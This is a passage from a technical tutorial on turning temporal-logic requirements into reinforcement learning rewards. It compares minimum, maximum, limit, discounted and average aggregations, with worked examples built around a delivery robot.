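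The running formula p = (¬c) S d has the values 1, 1, 0, 0, repeated forever, on the run that circles between customer and dock. So the minimum and limit inferior are 0, and the maximum and limit superior are 1. This agrees with the table of runs in the first section.

A random quantity that is always 0 or 1 has an expected value equal to the probability that it is 1. Under every policy, therefore,

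𝔼[lim sup r] = the probability of GF p,

and the other three aggregations give the satisfaction probabilities of their formulas in the same way. A policy that maximises the expected aggregate also maximises the satisfaction probability. There is no discount factor to choose and no approximation error.

If rewards can take values other than 0 and 1, a limit superior at or above a threshold does not guarantee that the rewards reach that threshold infinitely often. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) gives the sequence −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, …, whose limit superior is 0 although every reward is negative. This cannot happen when there are only finitely many different rewards, as in a finite process or an infinite process whose rewards are all 0 or 1.

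### Aggregate first, then take the expectation

The expected limit superior is not the limit superior of the expected rewards. Mayr and Munday illustrate this with two equally likely runs, one with rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the other with 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The robot can produce almost the same pair. It starts in the hall and tosses a coin to decide whether to go to the customer at once or wait one step first. After that it alternates between customer and hall. If the reward is d, the two signals are

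- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

Both runs contain infinitely many deliveries, so the expected limit superior is 1. But at every step from step 1 on, exactly one of the runs has a delivery and the expected reward is 0.5, so the limit superior of the expected reward is 0.5.

The error has a fixed direction for each aggregation. Writing inf and sup for the greatest lower bound and least upper bound over all steps, we have

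- 𝔼[min r] ≤ inf 𝔼[rₜ] and 𝔼[lim inf r] ≤ lim inf 𝔼[rₜ]
- 𝔼[max r] ≥ sup 𝔼[rₜ] and 𝔼[lim sup r] ≥ lim sup 𝔼[rₜ].

The inequality for the minimum holds because no reward in a run is below that run's minimum, so no expected reward is below the expected minimum. The same argument, with the direction reversed, works for the maximum. For the limits, we apply these comparisons to the signal from step t on and let t grow. A chart of the mean reward over many runs at each step can therefore make a policy look better than it is for safety and persistence, and worse for guarantee and recurrence.

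The gap can be as large as possible. If the robot has an independent 1% chance of entering the stairwell at each step, the expected reward for ¬s is 0.99 at every step, but the probability that it never enters the stairwell is 0.

Latched signals don't have this problem. The signal of H ¬s is 1 at step t only if no violation has occurred so far, so its expected value falls over time and approaches the probability of G ¬s. In the example, it is about 0.37 after 100 steps and tends to 0.

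### What each aggregation can express

Changing the monitor cannot correct the wrong choice of aggregation. Take any signal whose value at each step depends only on the labels so far, and let Φ be the set of prefixes on which it is 1. The minimum of the signal is 1 exactly on the traces whose prefixes are all in Φ. These traces form the set A(Φ), which is a safety property by definition, so the minimum can express only safety properties. The same argument covers the other aggregations, with E(Φ) for the maximum and R(Φ) and P(Φ) for the two limits. The argument holds however much memory the monitor has.

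| Aggregation | Properties it can express | Signal for G p | Signal for F p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | safety | p | none in general |
| Maximum | guarantee | none in general | p |
| Limit superior | recurrence | H p | O p |
| Limit inferior | persistence | H p | O p |

"None in general" allows for exceptions such as "there is a delivery at step 0", which is both a safety and a guarantee property.

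The requirement "every delivery is followed by a recharge" is a recurrence property but not a persistence property. A designer can express it with the limit superior of ¬p, but not with the minimum, the maximum or the limit inferior of any signal. Of the four, only the limit inferior can express "the robot recharges only finitely often".

For safety and guarantee properties, either limit works if the signal is latched. Without the latch, the objective changes. If a designer wants G p but takes the limit superior of p itself, a run with infinitely many violations still scores 1 as long as p is true infinitely often.

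### Signals that settle

A signal *settles* on a trace if it keeps the same value from some step on. Both limits then equal that value. The latched signals O p and H p settle on every trace, because each changes at most once. Among the properties that LTL can express, exactly the obligation properties have a monitor whose signal settles on every trace, at 1 if the trace has the property and at 0 if it doesn't.

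To prove this, suppose first that the signal of a past formula q settles in this way for a property Π. On every trace, the signal's limit superior and limit inferior both equal the truth value of Π. Hence GF q and FG q both express Π, so Π is both a recurrence and a persistence property. By the result in the second section, an LTL property in both classes is an obligation property.

Conversely, let Π be an obligation property with the normal form (G p₁ ∨ F q₁) ∧ … ∧ (G pₙ ∨ F qₙ). Replace each G with H and each F with O:

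s = (H p₁ ∨ O q₁) ∧ … ∧ (H pₙ ∨ O qₙ).

Each H pᵢ settles at the truth value of G pᵢ, and each O qᵢ at that of F qᵢ, so s settles at the truth value of Π. Each bracket can fall from 1 to 0 once and rise back to 1 once, so s changes at most 2n times.

The requirement "if there is ever a delivery, there is a recharge after some delivery" has the form G ¬d ∨ F(c ∧ O d). The table compares its settling signal with ¬p, the signal for the stricter requirement that every delivery is followed by a recharge.

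| Label | ∅ | {d} | ∅ | {c} | ∅ | {d} | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H ¬d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O(c ∧ O d) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H ¬d ∨ O(c ∧ O d) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the recharge, the settling signal stays at 1 for good, while ¬p falls back to 0 at every new delivery.

For the stricter requirement, the robot can prevent any monitor from settling at the right value. It makes a delivery and waits in the hall until the signal is 0. The signal must reach 0, because if the robot waited forever, the delivery would never be followed by a recharge. The robot then recharges and waits in the hall until the signal is 1, which must also happen, because waiting forever would now satisfy the requirement. It then makes another delivery and repeats the process. The signal changes infinitely often on the resulting trace, so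 it does not settle.

A designer can check a monitor by looking at its state graph. If some reachable cycle contains states with both outputs, the monitor can repeat it forever, and the signal doesn't settle on that trace. If no such cycle exists, the monitor can never return to a state it was in before a change of output, so the number of changes is smaller than the number of states. Manna and Pnueli build a similar limit into their automata for obligation properties. Each state has a rank from 0 to k that never decreases during a run and must increase whenever the automaton moves from a bad state to a good one. The automaton cannot move from a good state of rank k to a bad state, so it enters the good states at most k times and leaves them at most k times.

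With unlimited memory, a signal can settle on every trace without any such bound. The second section's example with n a's followed by a number of b's shows this, and it is not an obligation property.

An observer may be unable to tell that a signal has settled. If the robot never makes a delivery, H ¬d is 1 at every step, but no prefix rules out a later delivery. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a prefix *definitive* for a property if all its infinite continuations have the property. A prefix gives a definitive answer if it is definitive for the property or for its negation.

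Definitive answers are also harder to combine than signals. As Amjad and colleagues explain, before the first step neither F a nor F ¬a has a definitive answer, but F a ∨ F ¬a is certainly true. Most disjunctions of two "eventually" formulas without definitive answers have none either, so the answers for the parts don't determine the answer for the whole. With signals, the monitor computes O a ∨ O ¬a from its parts and outputs 1 at every step.

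### Obligation and reactivity

On the numbers 0 and 1, the maximum acts as "or" and the minimum as "and". The conjunctive forms of the two larger classes therefore translate directly into aggregations. If we write min pᵢ for the minimum of the signal of pᵢ, and similarly for the others, the truth values are

minᵢ max(min pᵢ, max qᵢ) for (G p₁ ∨ F q₁) ∧ … ∧ (G pₙ ∨ F qₙ), and

minᵢ max(lim sup pᵢ, lim inf qᵢ) for (GF p₁ ∨ FG q₁) ∧ … ∧ (GF pₙ ∨ FG qₙ).

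The outer minimum ranges over the n brackets. The monitor outputs 2n bits at each step, one for each past formula, and each bit has its own aggregation over time.

For example, "if there are infinitely many deliveries, there are infinitely many recharges" is GF c ∨ FG ¬d.

| Run | lim sup c | lim inf ¬d | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, hall, dock, hall, and round again for ever | 1 | 0 | 1 |
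| Hall, customer, then the hall for ever | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer, hall, dock, hall, then the customer for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here, too, the expectation must be taken last. Suppose a policy produces the first two runs with probability 0.5 each. Then lim sup c and lim inf ¬d both have an expected value of 0.5, so the maximum of their expected values is also 0.5. But the requirement holds on both runs, so the satisfaction probability is 1.

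For obligation properties, the settling signal s replaces all 2n signals, and either limit can aggregate it. But none of the four aggregations can express a reactivity property outside the recurrence and persistence classes with a single 0/1 signal.

A single signal with more values can still be enough. For GF c ∨ FG ¬d, let the signal be 2 at a recharge, 1 at a delivery and 0 otherwise. Its limit superior is 2 if there are infinitely many recharges, 1 if there are infinitely many deliveries but only finitely many recharges, and 0 if both stop. The requirement holds exactly when the limit superior is even. This is a *parity condition*, the acceptance condition of deterministic parity automata. The limit superior itself is not a suitable reward, because a run that violates the requirement scores 1, while a run that satisfies it because both deliveries and recharges stop scores 0.

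Splitting a requirement and aggregating its parts differently can also be useful. The stairwell requirement GF(n ∧ H(s → n)) is equivalent to G(s → n) ∧ GF n, so its truth value is the smaller of min(s → n) and lim sup n. The first part is a safety property. The second is a *liveness property*, meaning that every finite prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies it. Manna and Pnueli prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. If the property belongs to one of the classes other than safety, we can choose the liveness part from the same class.

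### Choosing between three reward streams

Consider a process in which the first action determines the rewards on all later transitions:

- **A** gives a reward of 1 on every tenth transition forever, and 0 on the others.
- **B** gives 1 on every transition with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0 on every transition.
- **C** gives 1 on the first twenty transitions and 0 from then on.

This fits into a Markov decision process with 34 states: one for the choice, a cycle of ten for A, two for B, and a chain of 21 for C. We treat the rewards as the signal of a past formula p, starting with the transition after the choice.

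The table gives the expected value of each aggregation, along with the average reward and the discounted sum with γ = 0.9. We multiply the discounted sum by 0.1 so that a signal of all 1s has a value of 1.

| Objective | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (G p) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| Maximum (F p) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | A and C |
| Limit superior (GF p) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Limit inferior (FG p) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
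| Average reward | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| Discounted sum × 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.5 | 0.878 | C |

A's signal contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so its limit superior is 1 and its limit inferior is 0. C's signal also contains both values, but only the 0s occur infinitely often. B's signal is all 1s or all 0s, depending on the coin flip. Every objective gives 1 to a signal of all 1s and 0 to a signal of all 0s, so B scores 0.5 in every row.

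For the discounted sums, we count the first transition after the choice as t = 0. A's rewards then come at t = 9, 19, 29 and so on, so its discounted sum is 0.1 × 0.9⁹ / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.059. C's twenty rewards give 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.878.

If p must be true infinitely often, action A satisfies the requirement with probability 1, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0. The average reward favours B because it measures how often p is true. The discounted sum favours C because it gives most weight to the early steps, so an agent that maximises it chooses an action that never satisfies the requirement.

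The table also shows how latching works. If we replace p with O p, A's signal is 1 from the tenth transition on, C's is 1 from the start, and B's is unchanged. Both limits then give 1, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C, the same values as the maximum of p. If we replace p with H p, A's signal is always 0 and C's is 0 after twenty transitions, so both limits give the same values as the minimum of p.

The expectation is one way to combine many possible runs into one number. *Quantitative Language Automata (2025)* applies the same aggregations a second time, across sets or distributions of traces. If we score each action by its worst possible run, B gets 0 in every row. A, B and C then tie under the minimum and the limit inferior, and A scores highest under the average.

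### Signals with other values

Graded facts produce signals with values between 0 and 1, and other signals measure waiting times or power consumption. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends the four classes to such signals. A *quantitative property* assigns a value to every trace, here a real number or infinity. It is *safe* if, whenever a trace has a value below some number v, it has a finite prefix for which the least upper bound of the values of all traces with that prefix is also below v. It is *co-safe* if the same holds in the other direction, so that a finite prefix can always refute a false claim that the value is at most v. Co-safety corresponds to the guarantee class.

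Their examples come from a system that receives requests and grants them after some number of clock ticks. The minimal response time is safe, because "the minimum is at least 4" is refuted once a request is granted after 3 ticks. The maximal response time is co-safe, because "the maximum is at most 4" is refuted once a request has waited for 5 ticks. For the long-run average response time, no finite prefix can refute a lower or an upper bound.

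An *Inf-property* is a quantitative property whose value on a trace is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the values π(u) assigned to the trace's prefixes u. *Sup-properties*, *LimInf-properties* and *LimSup-properties* instead use the supremum (least upper bound), limit inferior and limit superior, respectively. Boker and colleagues prove that the Inf-properties are exactly the safe properties and the Sup-properties are exactly the co-safe ones.

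The proof for safety resembles the test with Pref(Π) in the second section. Let best(u) be the least upper bound of the values of all traces that start with u. A property is safe exactly when the value of every trace is the infimum of best(u) over its prefixes u, so every safe property is an Inf-property. Conversely, suppose the value of every trace is the infimum of some π over its prefixes. Every trace that starts with u then has value at most π(u), so best(u) is at most π(u). The infimum of best(u) along a trace is therefore at most the trace's value. It is also at least that value, because best(u) is at least the trace's value for each prefix u. The two are therefore equal, and the property is safe.

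A designer therefore cannot overcome the limits of the minimum by using real numbers. If the infimum of a signal is 1 on the traces with some property and 0 on all others, that property is a safety property. The infimum can identify some other properties if it only has to be positive, rather than 1, on the traces that satisfy them. Suppose the reward is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of recharges so far. The infimum is positive exactly when the robot recharges only finitely often, which is a persistence property but not a safety property. However, a run with nine recharges scores 0.1 and a run with none scores 1, although both satisfy the requirement, so the expected infimum is not the satisfaction probability. The reward also requires an unbounded counter, which no finite monitor has.

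Latching also works for quantitative properties. If we replace π(u) with the smallest value so far, the new signal never rises, and its limit inferior and limit superior both equal the infimum of the old signal. So every Inf-property is also a LimInf-property and a LimSup-property. The same holds for every Sup-property, using the largest value so far. A finite automaton can store the smallest or largest value so far in its state, which multiplies the number of states by at most the number of different rewards.

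LimInf-properties generalise persistence, and LimSup-properties generalise recurrence. If the response times in a run are 5, 1, 3, 3, 3, …, the minimal response time is 1, but the "tail-minimal" response time, which ignores any finite number of requests, is 3. Boker and colleagues show that tail-minimal response time is a LimInf-property.

They also prove that every LimInf-property is the least upper bound of countably many Inf-properties, just as every persistence property is a countable union of safety properties. They conjecture the converse but do not prove it in general. If the property takes only finitely many real values, the converse follows from the 0/1 case. For each value v, the traces with value at least v form a persistence property, defined by some set of good prefixes. We can assign each prefix the highest v such that the prefix is good for v and for all lower values, and the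 limit inferior of these numbers is the value of the trace.

*Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works with all four aggregations on finite automata. It can check, for instance, whether a property defined with a limit superior is safe. This problem is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic automata but takes polynomial time for deterministic ones, such as monitors.

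With general rewards, a high expected aggregate no longer means a high probability of success. Mayr and Munday point out that a policy that maximises the expected limit superior may have a high probability of a negative result, offset by a very large one on the remaining runs. For example, a policy whose limit superior is 1,000 with probability 0.01 and −1 otherwise has an expected value of 9.01, which is higher than that of a policy whose limit superior is always 5.

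The discounted sum also belongs to this hierarchy. Boker and colleagues call a property *discounting* if, for every margin of error, some fixed number of steps is enough to determine the value to within that margin on every trace. They prove that the discounting properties are exactly those that are both safe and co-safe. With γ = 0.9 and the factor of 0.1 from the table, the first 44 rewards determine the discounted sum to within 0.01. If a discounting property takes only the values 0 and 1, knowing its value to within a margin below 1 means knowing it exactly, so such a property is always decided after a fixed number of steps.

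## Why a discounted sum or an average is a different objective

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum or an average of rewards, not a minimum or a limit. Whether they suit a temporal requirement depends on what the designer demands of the *return*, meaning the discounted sum or the average along one run. There are three demands to keep apart:

- **Exact value:** the return is 1 on every trace with the property and 0 on every other trace.
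- **Threshold:** the traces with the property are exactly those whose return is at least some number v, or exactly those whose return is above v.
- **Best policy:** every policy that maximises the expected return also maximises the satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are.

An exact value also meets the other two demands, because the expected return is then the satisfaction probability. In the table, "yes" means that every property in the class has a finite monitor that can meet the demand. The designer may attach any rewards to the monitor, not only 0 and 1, but must choose them without knowing the transition probabilities.

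| Class | Discounted: exact value | Discounted: threshold | Discounted: best policy | Average: exact value | Average: threshold | Average: best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided within a fixed number of steps | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Safety, guarantee | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Obligation | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Recurrence, persistence, reactivity | no | no | no | no | no | no |

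### Traces that begin alike have similar discounted sums

Suppose that all rewards lie between −M and M, and take two traces with the same first n labels. The monitor gives them the same rewards at steps 0 to n − 1, and each later pair of rewards differs by at most 2M. The two discounted sums therefore differ by at most

2M(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = 2Mγⁿ/(1 − γ),

which tends to 0 as n grows. The size of the monitor does not appear in this bound, so extra memory doesn't help.

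Suppose the discounted sum is exactly 1 when a property holds and 0 when it doesn't. Then the property is decided after a fixed number of steps, since the previous section noted that this is true of any discounting property with only the values 0 and 1. Any n that makes the bound smaller than 1 is enough. Conversely, if the first n labels always decide the property, a monitor that counts to n can give a single reward of 1/γⁿ⁻¹ at step n − 1 when the prefix is good, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is exactly 1 or 0.

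Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) call such properties *finitary* in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. "A delivery within the first ten steps" is finitary, but F d is not. The finitary properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. A finitary property is both because a prefix of length n is enough to determine whether the trace satisfies or violates it. Conversely, suppose that a safety and guarantee property has undecided prefixes of every length. Since there are finitely many labels, some first label begins arbitrarily long undecided prefixes, some second label continues it in the same way, and so on. This produces a trace on which every prefix is undecided. That is a contradiction, because some prefix must confirm the property if the trace has it (guarantee) or refute it if the trace doesn't (safety).

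Boker and colleagues use continuity to prove the quantitative version of this equivalence. A property that is both safe and co-safe is continuous. Every continuous function on the space of traces over finitely many labels is uniformly continuous, and uniform continuity is the same as discounting.

The same bound limits what a threshold on the discounted sum can express. Suppose a trace has a discounted sum below v by δ. After enough steps, no continuation can change the sum by δ or more, so every trace with that prefix also has a sum below v. Every violation of "the sum is at least v" can therefore be detected from a finite prefix, so "the sum is at least v" is a safety property. Its negation, "the sum is below v", is a guarantee property, and reversing the signs of the rewards and of v shows that "the sum is above v" is also a guarantee property.

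Every safety or guarantee property can be expressed as a threshold on a discounted sum of rewards. If the reward is 1 when p holds and 0 otherwise, G p holds exactly when the sum reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − γ), and F p holds exactly when the sum is above 0. No choice of rewards, memory and threshold can express "infinitely many deliveries", which is neither a safety nor a guarantee property.

### A correct threshold can still lead to the wrong policy

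A run satisfies F p if its sum is above 0, no matter how far above, but the expected sum also depends on how large each run's sum is. Suppose the robot is in a hall and has two actions. Taking the shortcut brings it to the customer at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in a pit forever. Waiting for a door to open brings it to the customer with probability 0.01 at each step. A robot that always waits delivers with probability 1.

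Let the reward be the latched signal O d, and multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ. The scaled sum is γᵏ if the first delivery comes at step k, and 0 if there is no delivery. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that standard discounted methods value a first visit to a target this way. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut has value 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and waiting has value 0.009/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 0.083. A robot that maximises the discounted sum therefore takes the shortcut and fails half the time, although it could always succeed by waiting.

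Safety has the opposite problem, because late violations barely reduce the discounted sum. Let γ = 0.99 and let the signal be H ¬s, where s means that the robot is in the stairwell. A policy with a 0.1% chance of entering the stairwell at each step from step 1 on violates the requirement with probability 1, but its scaled sum is about 0.910. A policy that enters at step 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise never enters violates the requirement with probability only 0.1, but its scaled sum is lower, at 0.901.

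*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that for F b, no discounted reward with a fixed discount factor meets the best-policy demand, even if the reward depends on the entire history. The proof also uses a process with a fast action and a slow one. In the first version of the process, the fast action always reaches b and the slow one never does, so the rewards must give the fast run a strictly higher sum. In the second version, the slow action has a tiny chance of reaching b at each step, and the fast action has a tiny chance of failing. If these chances are small enough, the expected sums barely change and the fast action still has the higher one, even though only the slow action now reaches b with probability 1.

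In the process that Alur and colleagues use, a run that reaches b stays there forever. F b, GF b and FG b therefore hold on the same runs, so the same proof rules out a discounted reward for recurrence and persistence. They note that a small change to the proof covers safety.

### The average and signals that settle

The average along one trace is the average reward without the expectation. If a signal settles, its average is the value it settles at, however late that happens. The previous section gave every obligation property a signal that settles at 1 on the traces with the property and at 0 on the others, so the signal's average is exactly 1 on the former and 0 on the latter. Alur and colleagues give a reward machine of this kind for safety and reachability.

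The reward signal still needs a monitor's memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the car's position, action and next position, a car that visits once and then stays away ends up repeating the same move as a car that never visits. Both have the same average reward, because the average does not depend on any finite beginning. So if the first car is optimal, the second is too, although it fails the task. A monitor that distinguishes no visits, one visit and more than one solves this by outputting 1 only when the car has visited exactly once.

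If a signal never settles, its long-run average can be 0 when a property holds and 1 when a property fails. Suppose the signal is 1 when p is true and 0 otherwise, and p is true only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Then p is true infinitely often, so GF p holds, but the signal is 1 at only 20 of the first million steps, and its long-run average is 0. If p is instead false at exactly these steps, FG p is false but the average is 1.

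Changing the rewards or the threshold doesn't repair this. Suppose a finite monitor gives an average of at least v to exactly the traces with infinitely many b's. If b stops occurring after some prefix, the trace violates the requirement, and the monitor eventually repeats a loop while it reads labels without b. The average of this loop must therefore be below v. A finite monitor has only finitely many such loops, so the highest of their averages is also below v. If b instead occurs forever but with longer and longer gaps, the monitor spends almost all its time in these loops, so the average of the trace is at most their highest average. This average is below v even though b occurs infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to a threshold of the form "above v".

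This argument extends to every LTL property outside the obligation class. The second section implies that the automaton for such a property has a component with both an accepting and a rejecting limit set. If the whole component is accepting, we repeat a rejecting loop for longer and longer stretches and visit the entire component between them. The resulting trace has the property, but its average is no higher than the best average of traces that repeat the rejecting loop forever. If the whole component is rejecting, we use an accepting loop instead and obtain a trace that lacks the property but has too high an average. So among LTL properties, a finite monitor and a threshold on the average capture exactly the obligation properties.

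With an unbounded counter, a threshold on the average reward can separate traces where b occurs infinitely often from those where it doesn't. Let the reward be k/(k + 1), where k is the number of b's so far. The average is 1 when b occurs infinitely often and less than 1 otherwise. But a trace with nine b's still has an average of 0.9, so maximising the expected average would give a lot of credit for failed runs.

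### Finite memory removes the rare patterns but not the preference for frequency

A policy needs to count without limit to deliver at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. When a finite-memory policy acts in a finite process, the policy's memory and the product's state together form a finite *Markov chain*, a process with no choices left. With probability 1, the run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and visits each of them with a fixed positive long-run frequency. The average of p is positive if p is true in any of these states, and 1 if p is true in all of them. So under such a policy, GF p has the same probability as "the average is above 0", and FG p has the same probability as "the average is 1".

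Kazemi and colleagues use a two-state process to show what infinite memory adds. The requirement is GF a (visit a infinitely often), and the agent earns 1 for each step it stays in the state without a. An agent that visits a after longer and longer intervals satisfies the requirement and has an average reward of 1, the highest possible. A finite-memory agent that satisfies the requirement must spend a positive fraction f of its time at a, so its average is at most 1 − f. If it always stays away for k rewarded steps before visiting a, its average is k/(k + 2), so an average of 0.99 requires k = 198.

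Even with finite memory, the expected average is not a satisfaction probability. It multiplies the probability of ending up in each set of states by the frequency of p in that set, but for GF p any positive frequency should count fully. Option A in the previous section, which is certain to give a reward on every tenth transition, therefore has a lower average than option B, which has probability 0.5 of giving a reward on every transition. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) uses this comparison to explain why the frequency of rewards is the wrong measure.

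For FG p, the error is the opposite, because the average gives credit for frequencies below 1, which should count for nothing. A run on which p fails at every tenth step violates FG p but has an average of 0.9. An option on which p holds either always or never, with probability 0.5 each, satisfies FG p half the time but has a lower expected average, 0.5.

Alur and colleagues use this conflict to prove that, with the average, no finite reward machine that reads only labels meets the best-policy demand for GF b. The machine must give every loop with b at each step a higher average than any loop without b, since otherwise an agent choosing between the two could choose wrongly. There are finitely many loops, so there is a smallest margin between the two kinds. A loop with one b after very many empty labels has an average close to that of a loop without b. Suppose one action leads to this sparse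 loop for certain, and another leads, with probability slightly below 1, to a loop with b at every step. The second action has the higher expected average but the lower probability of GF b. Swapping b and its absence gives a similar proof for persistence.

### Discount factors close to 1

A practitioner may object that discounting is harmless if γ is close enough to 1. For latched signals in a known finite process, this is right. Suppose that a signal settles at step T. Its scaled discounted sum can differ from the final value only because of the rewards before T, whose total weight is

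(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = 1 − γᵀ ≤ (1 − γ)T.

So for every policy, the expected scaled sum is within (1 − γ)𝔼[T] of the satisfaction probability. A finite product has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and some of them achieve the best possible values. Let m be the largest expected settling time among them, and let ε be the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. If

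2(1 − γ)m < ε,

the errors are too small to lift a worse policy above the best one. (The expected settling time is finite because a finite Markov chain reaches its final set of states in finite expected time, and the signal no longer changes there.) The bound covers O p, H p and the settling signals for all obligation properties.

The required factor therefore depends on how slowly the signal settles and how small the differences between policies are. In the example with the door, let q be the probability that the door opens at each step, and let σ be the probability that the shortcut succeeds. If q is smaller than σ, waiting has the higher discounted sum exactly when

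1 − γ < q(1 − σ)/(σ(1 − q)).

| Door opens with probability q | Shortcut succeeds with probability σ | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9899 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.999999 |

Every fixed γ fails for some small enough q, and a learner does not know q in advance and can't reliably find it out. Yang and colleagues consider two processes with the same two actions. In the first, one action sometimes leads to the goal and the other sometimes leads to a trap. In the second, the actions swap roles. Each attempt at either action moves the learner out of the start state with probability p, so after N attempts the learner has seen such a move with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.000001 and N = 10,000, this is about 1%, and until the learner sees a move it can only guess which process it is in. Yang and colleagues prove that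 a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples fixed in advance, only for finitary formulas. These are the same properties for which a discounted sum can take exact values.

Kazemi and colleagues note that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. The differences between the values of good and bad actions may also become too small for a neural network to represent.

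For the raw signal of a recurrence property, no discount factor is close enough. Option A gives its first reward on the tenth transition, so its scaled discounted sum is

γ⁹/(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).

Each of the ten terms in the denominator is at least γ⁹, so option A's value is at most 0.1 for every discount factor γ. Option B's value is always 0.5, which is higher, although only A is certain to satisfy the requirement.

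*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite Markov decision process has a *Blackwell discount factor*, above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also optimal for the average. Raising γ above this factor therefore amounts to optimizing the average. The designer wants this for settling signals, whose average is the satisfaction probability, but not for GF p, where the average favors policies that make p true more often.

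Sadigh and colleagues proposed a method that rewards the good transitions of an automaton and penalises the bad ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, a discount factor near 1 and a large enough penalty would lead to such a policy. Hahn and colleagues later stated the objection as a theorem, which shows that the method can fail to find an optimal policy.

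### Translations to average reward

Alur and colleagues ruled out translating LTL to average reward with machines that read labels, but left open whether a machine tailored to the states and actions of the process could do it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that such machines can translate all omega-regular properties to average reward.

The translation rewards the agent for following a plan instead of for each b. An *end component* is a set of product states with a choice of permitted actions in each. Using only those actions, the agent can stay in the set forever and reach any state in it from any other. The component is accepting if visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the requirement, and simple if it permits exactly one action in each state. The machine assigns an accepting simple component to each state that belongs to one, and gives a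 reward of 1 at every step while the agent follows the assigned actions. A plan with b on every tenth step then receives as much reward as one with b on every step, so the frequency of b no longer matters.

The agent must be limited to one action per state. Suppose it should visit s₁ infinitely often, and in s₀ it can either stay or move to s₁. Both states belong to an accepting component. If the machine rewarded the agent just for being in the component, the agent could stay in s₀ forever and earn the maximum reward without meeting the requirement.

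The learner isn't told which transitions are possible, so the machine records every transition it has seen and computes the components from this record. If the agent deviates from the plan, it receives no reward until it discovers a new transition. Every policy's average is at most its satisfaction probability, and the best possible average equals the best possible satisfaction probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best average is therefore within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability. The machine is exponentially large because it has to store sets of transitions. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities, a machine of the same size as the automaton is enough.

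Kazemi and colleagues use less memory but make more assumptions. They assume that the requirement is an *absolute liveness* property, meaning that a trace that satisfies it still does when any finite prefix is added. They also assume that the process is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other. Then the highest achievable probability of satisfying the property is either 0 or 1. Option B, with its irreversible coin toss, can't occur in a communicating process, so frequency and probability no longer conflict in the same way.

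The automaton can still get trapped. For FG a ∨ FG ¬a, it may commit to one half of the requirement and be unable to switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton but carries a penalty, which must be large enough that resetting forever is not worthwhile. If p is a lower bound on the long-run frequency of resets under all deterministic stationary policies that reset forever, a penalty above 1/p is enough. Like the critical discount factor, this threshold depends on the unknown process.

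Their guarantee also applies only to deterministic stationary policies on the product. In a process with two states, only one of them labelled a, an agent with unlimited memory could stay at a for one step, then two, then three, and so on, leaving briefly between stays. It would get the same average reward as an agent that stays at a forever, but it would violate the requirement FG a.

### Can rewards express every goal?

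These results bear on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a scalar reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) finds tasks in particular environments that no Markov reward expresses, and gives polynomial-time algorithms that construct such a reward whenever one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that scalar Markov rewards can express almost no risk-sensitive tasks. The proof shows that a reward function cannot in general reproduce a nonlinear increasing transformation of each run's return. Scoring a run as 1 if its return is above a threshold and 0 if it is below is a similar transformation, which helps explain why a correct threshold doesn't ensure the best policy.

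Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask instead what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. Four standard axioms of rational choice give each history h a utility u(h), and a fifth concerns adding a transition at the beginning. Together, the five axioms hold exactly when the utility has the form

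u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is the first transition and the discount γ(t), from 0 to 1 inclusive, may vary from one transition to another.

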